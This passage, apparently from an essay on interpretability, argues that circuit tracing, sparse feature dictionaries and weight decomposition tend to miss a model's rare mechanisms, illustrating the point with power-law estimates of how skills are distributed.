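A random sample of prompts would be fairer, but it would still find common circuits repeatedly and miss most of the rare ones. The quantization model gives an idea of how rare they could be. Suppose each token depends on one of infinitely many skills, and α is 0.083. The thousandth most common skill would then come up about once in 22,000 tokens, and the millionth about once in 40 million.

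Under these assumptions, a researcher would find about 710 different skills by tracing 1,000 random tokens and about 6,000 by tracing 10,000. The total would rise almost as fast as the number of tokens, so it would mostly measure how much tracing the researcher had done.

Together, the rare skills would matter a good deal. The 1,000 most common skills would cover only 46% of tokens, and the million most common would cover 70%. But these figures depend heavily on the slope of the power law. With the slope of −1.24 that Michaud and colleagues measured from their clusters, the first 1,000 skills would cover 83%. The two slopes are within the margin of error of each other, so we can't yet tell whether a sample of prompts would miss about half of what a model does or only a small part.

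Dictionaries of learned features have a similar problem. In 2024, a team at Anthropic led by Adly Templeton found about 12 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that is now several generations old. Adler and Shavit quote the team on how complete this set was: "We think it's quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short." A model can store facts about a small town, for example, even if the dictionary has no feature for it. If a circuit involves that town, the missing step will appear in the attribution graph as part of an error node or under a broader feature, such as one for towns in general.

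Decomposing the weights can still miss rare mechanisms, because the method uses samples of text to learn which subcomponents matter. Bushnaq and colleagues count a subcomponent as in use only if its average importance is above one in a million. A mechanism that was essential for one token in every two million, and irrelevant for the rest, wouldn't be counted.

Researchers who suspect that a model has a rare behaviour can write prompts to trigger it, but this doesn't help them find circuits for behaviours that nobody has thought to test.
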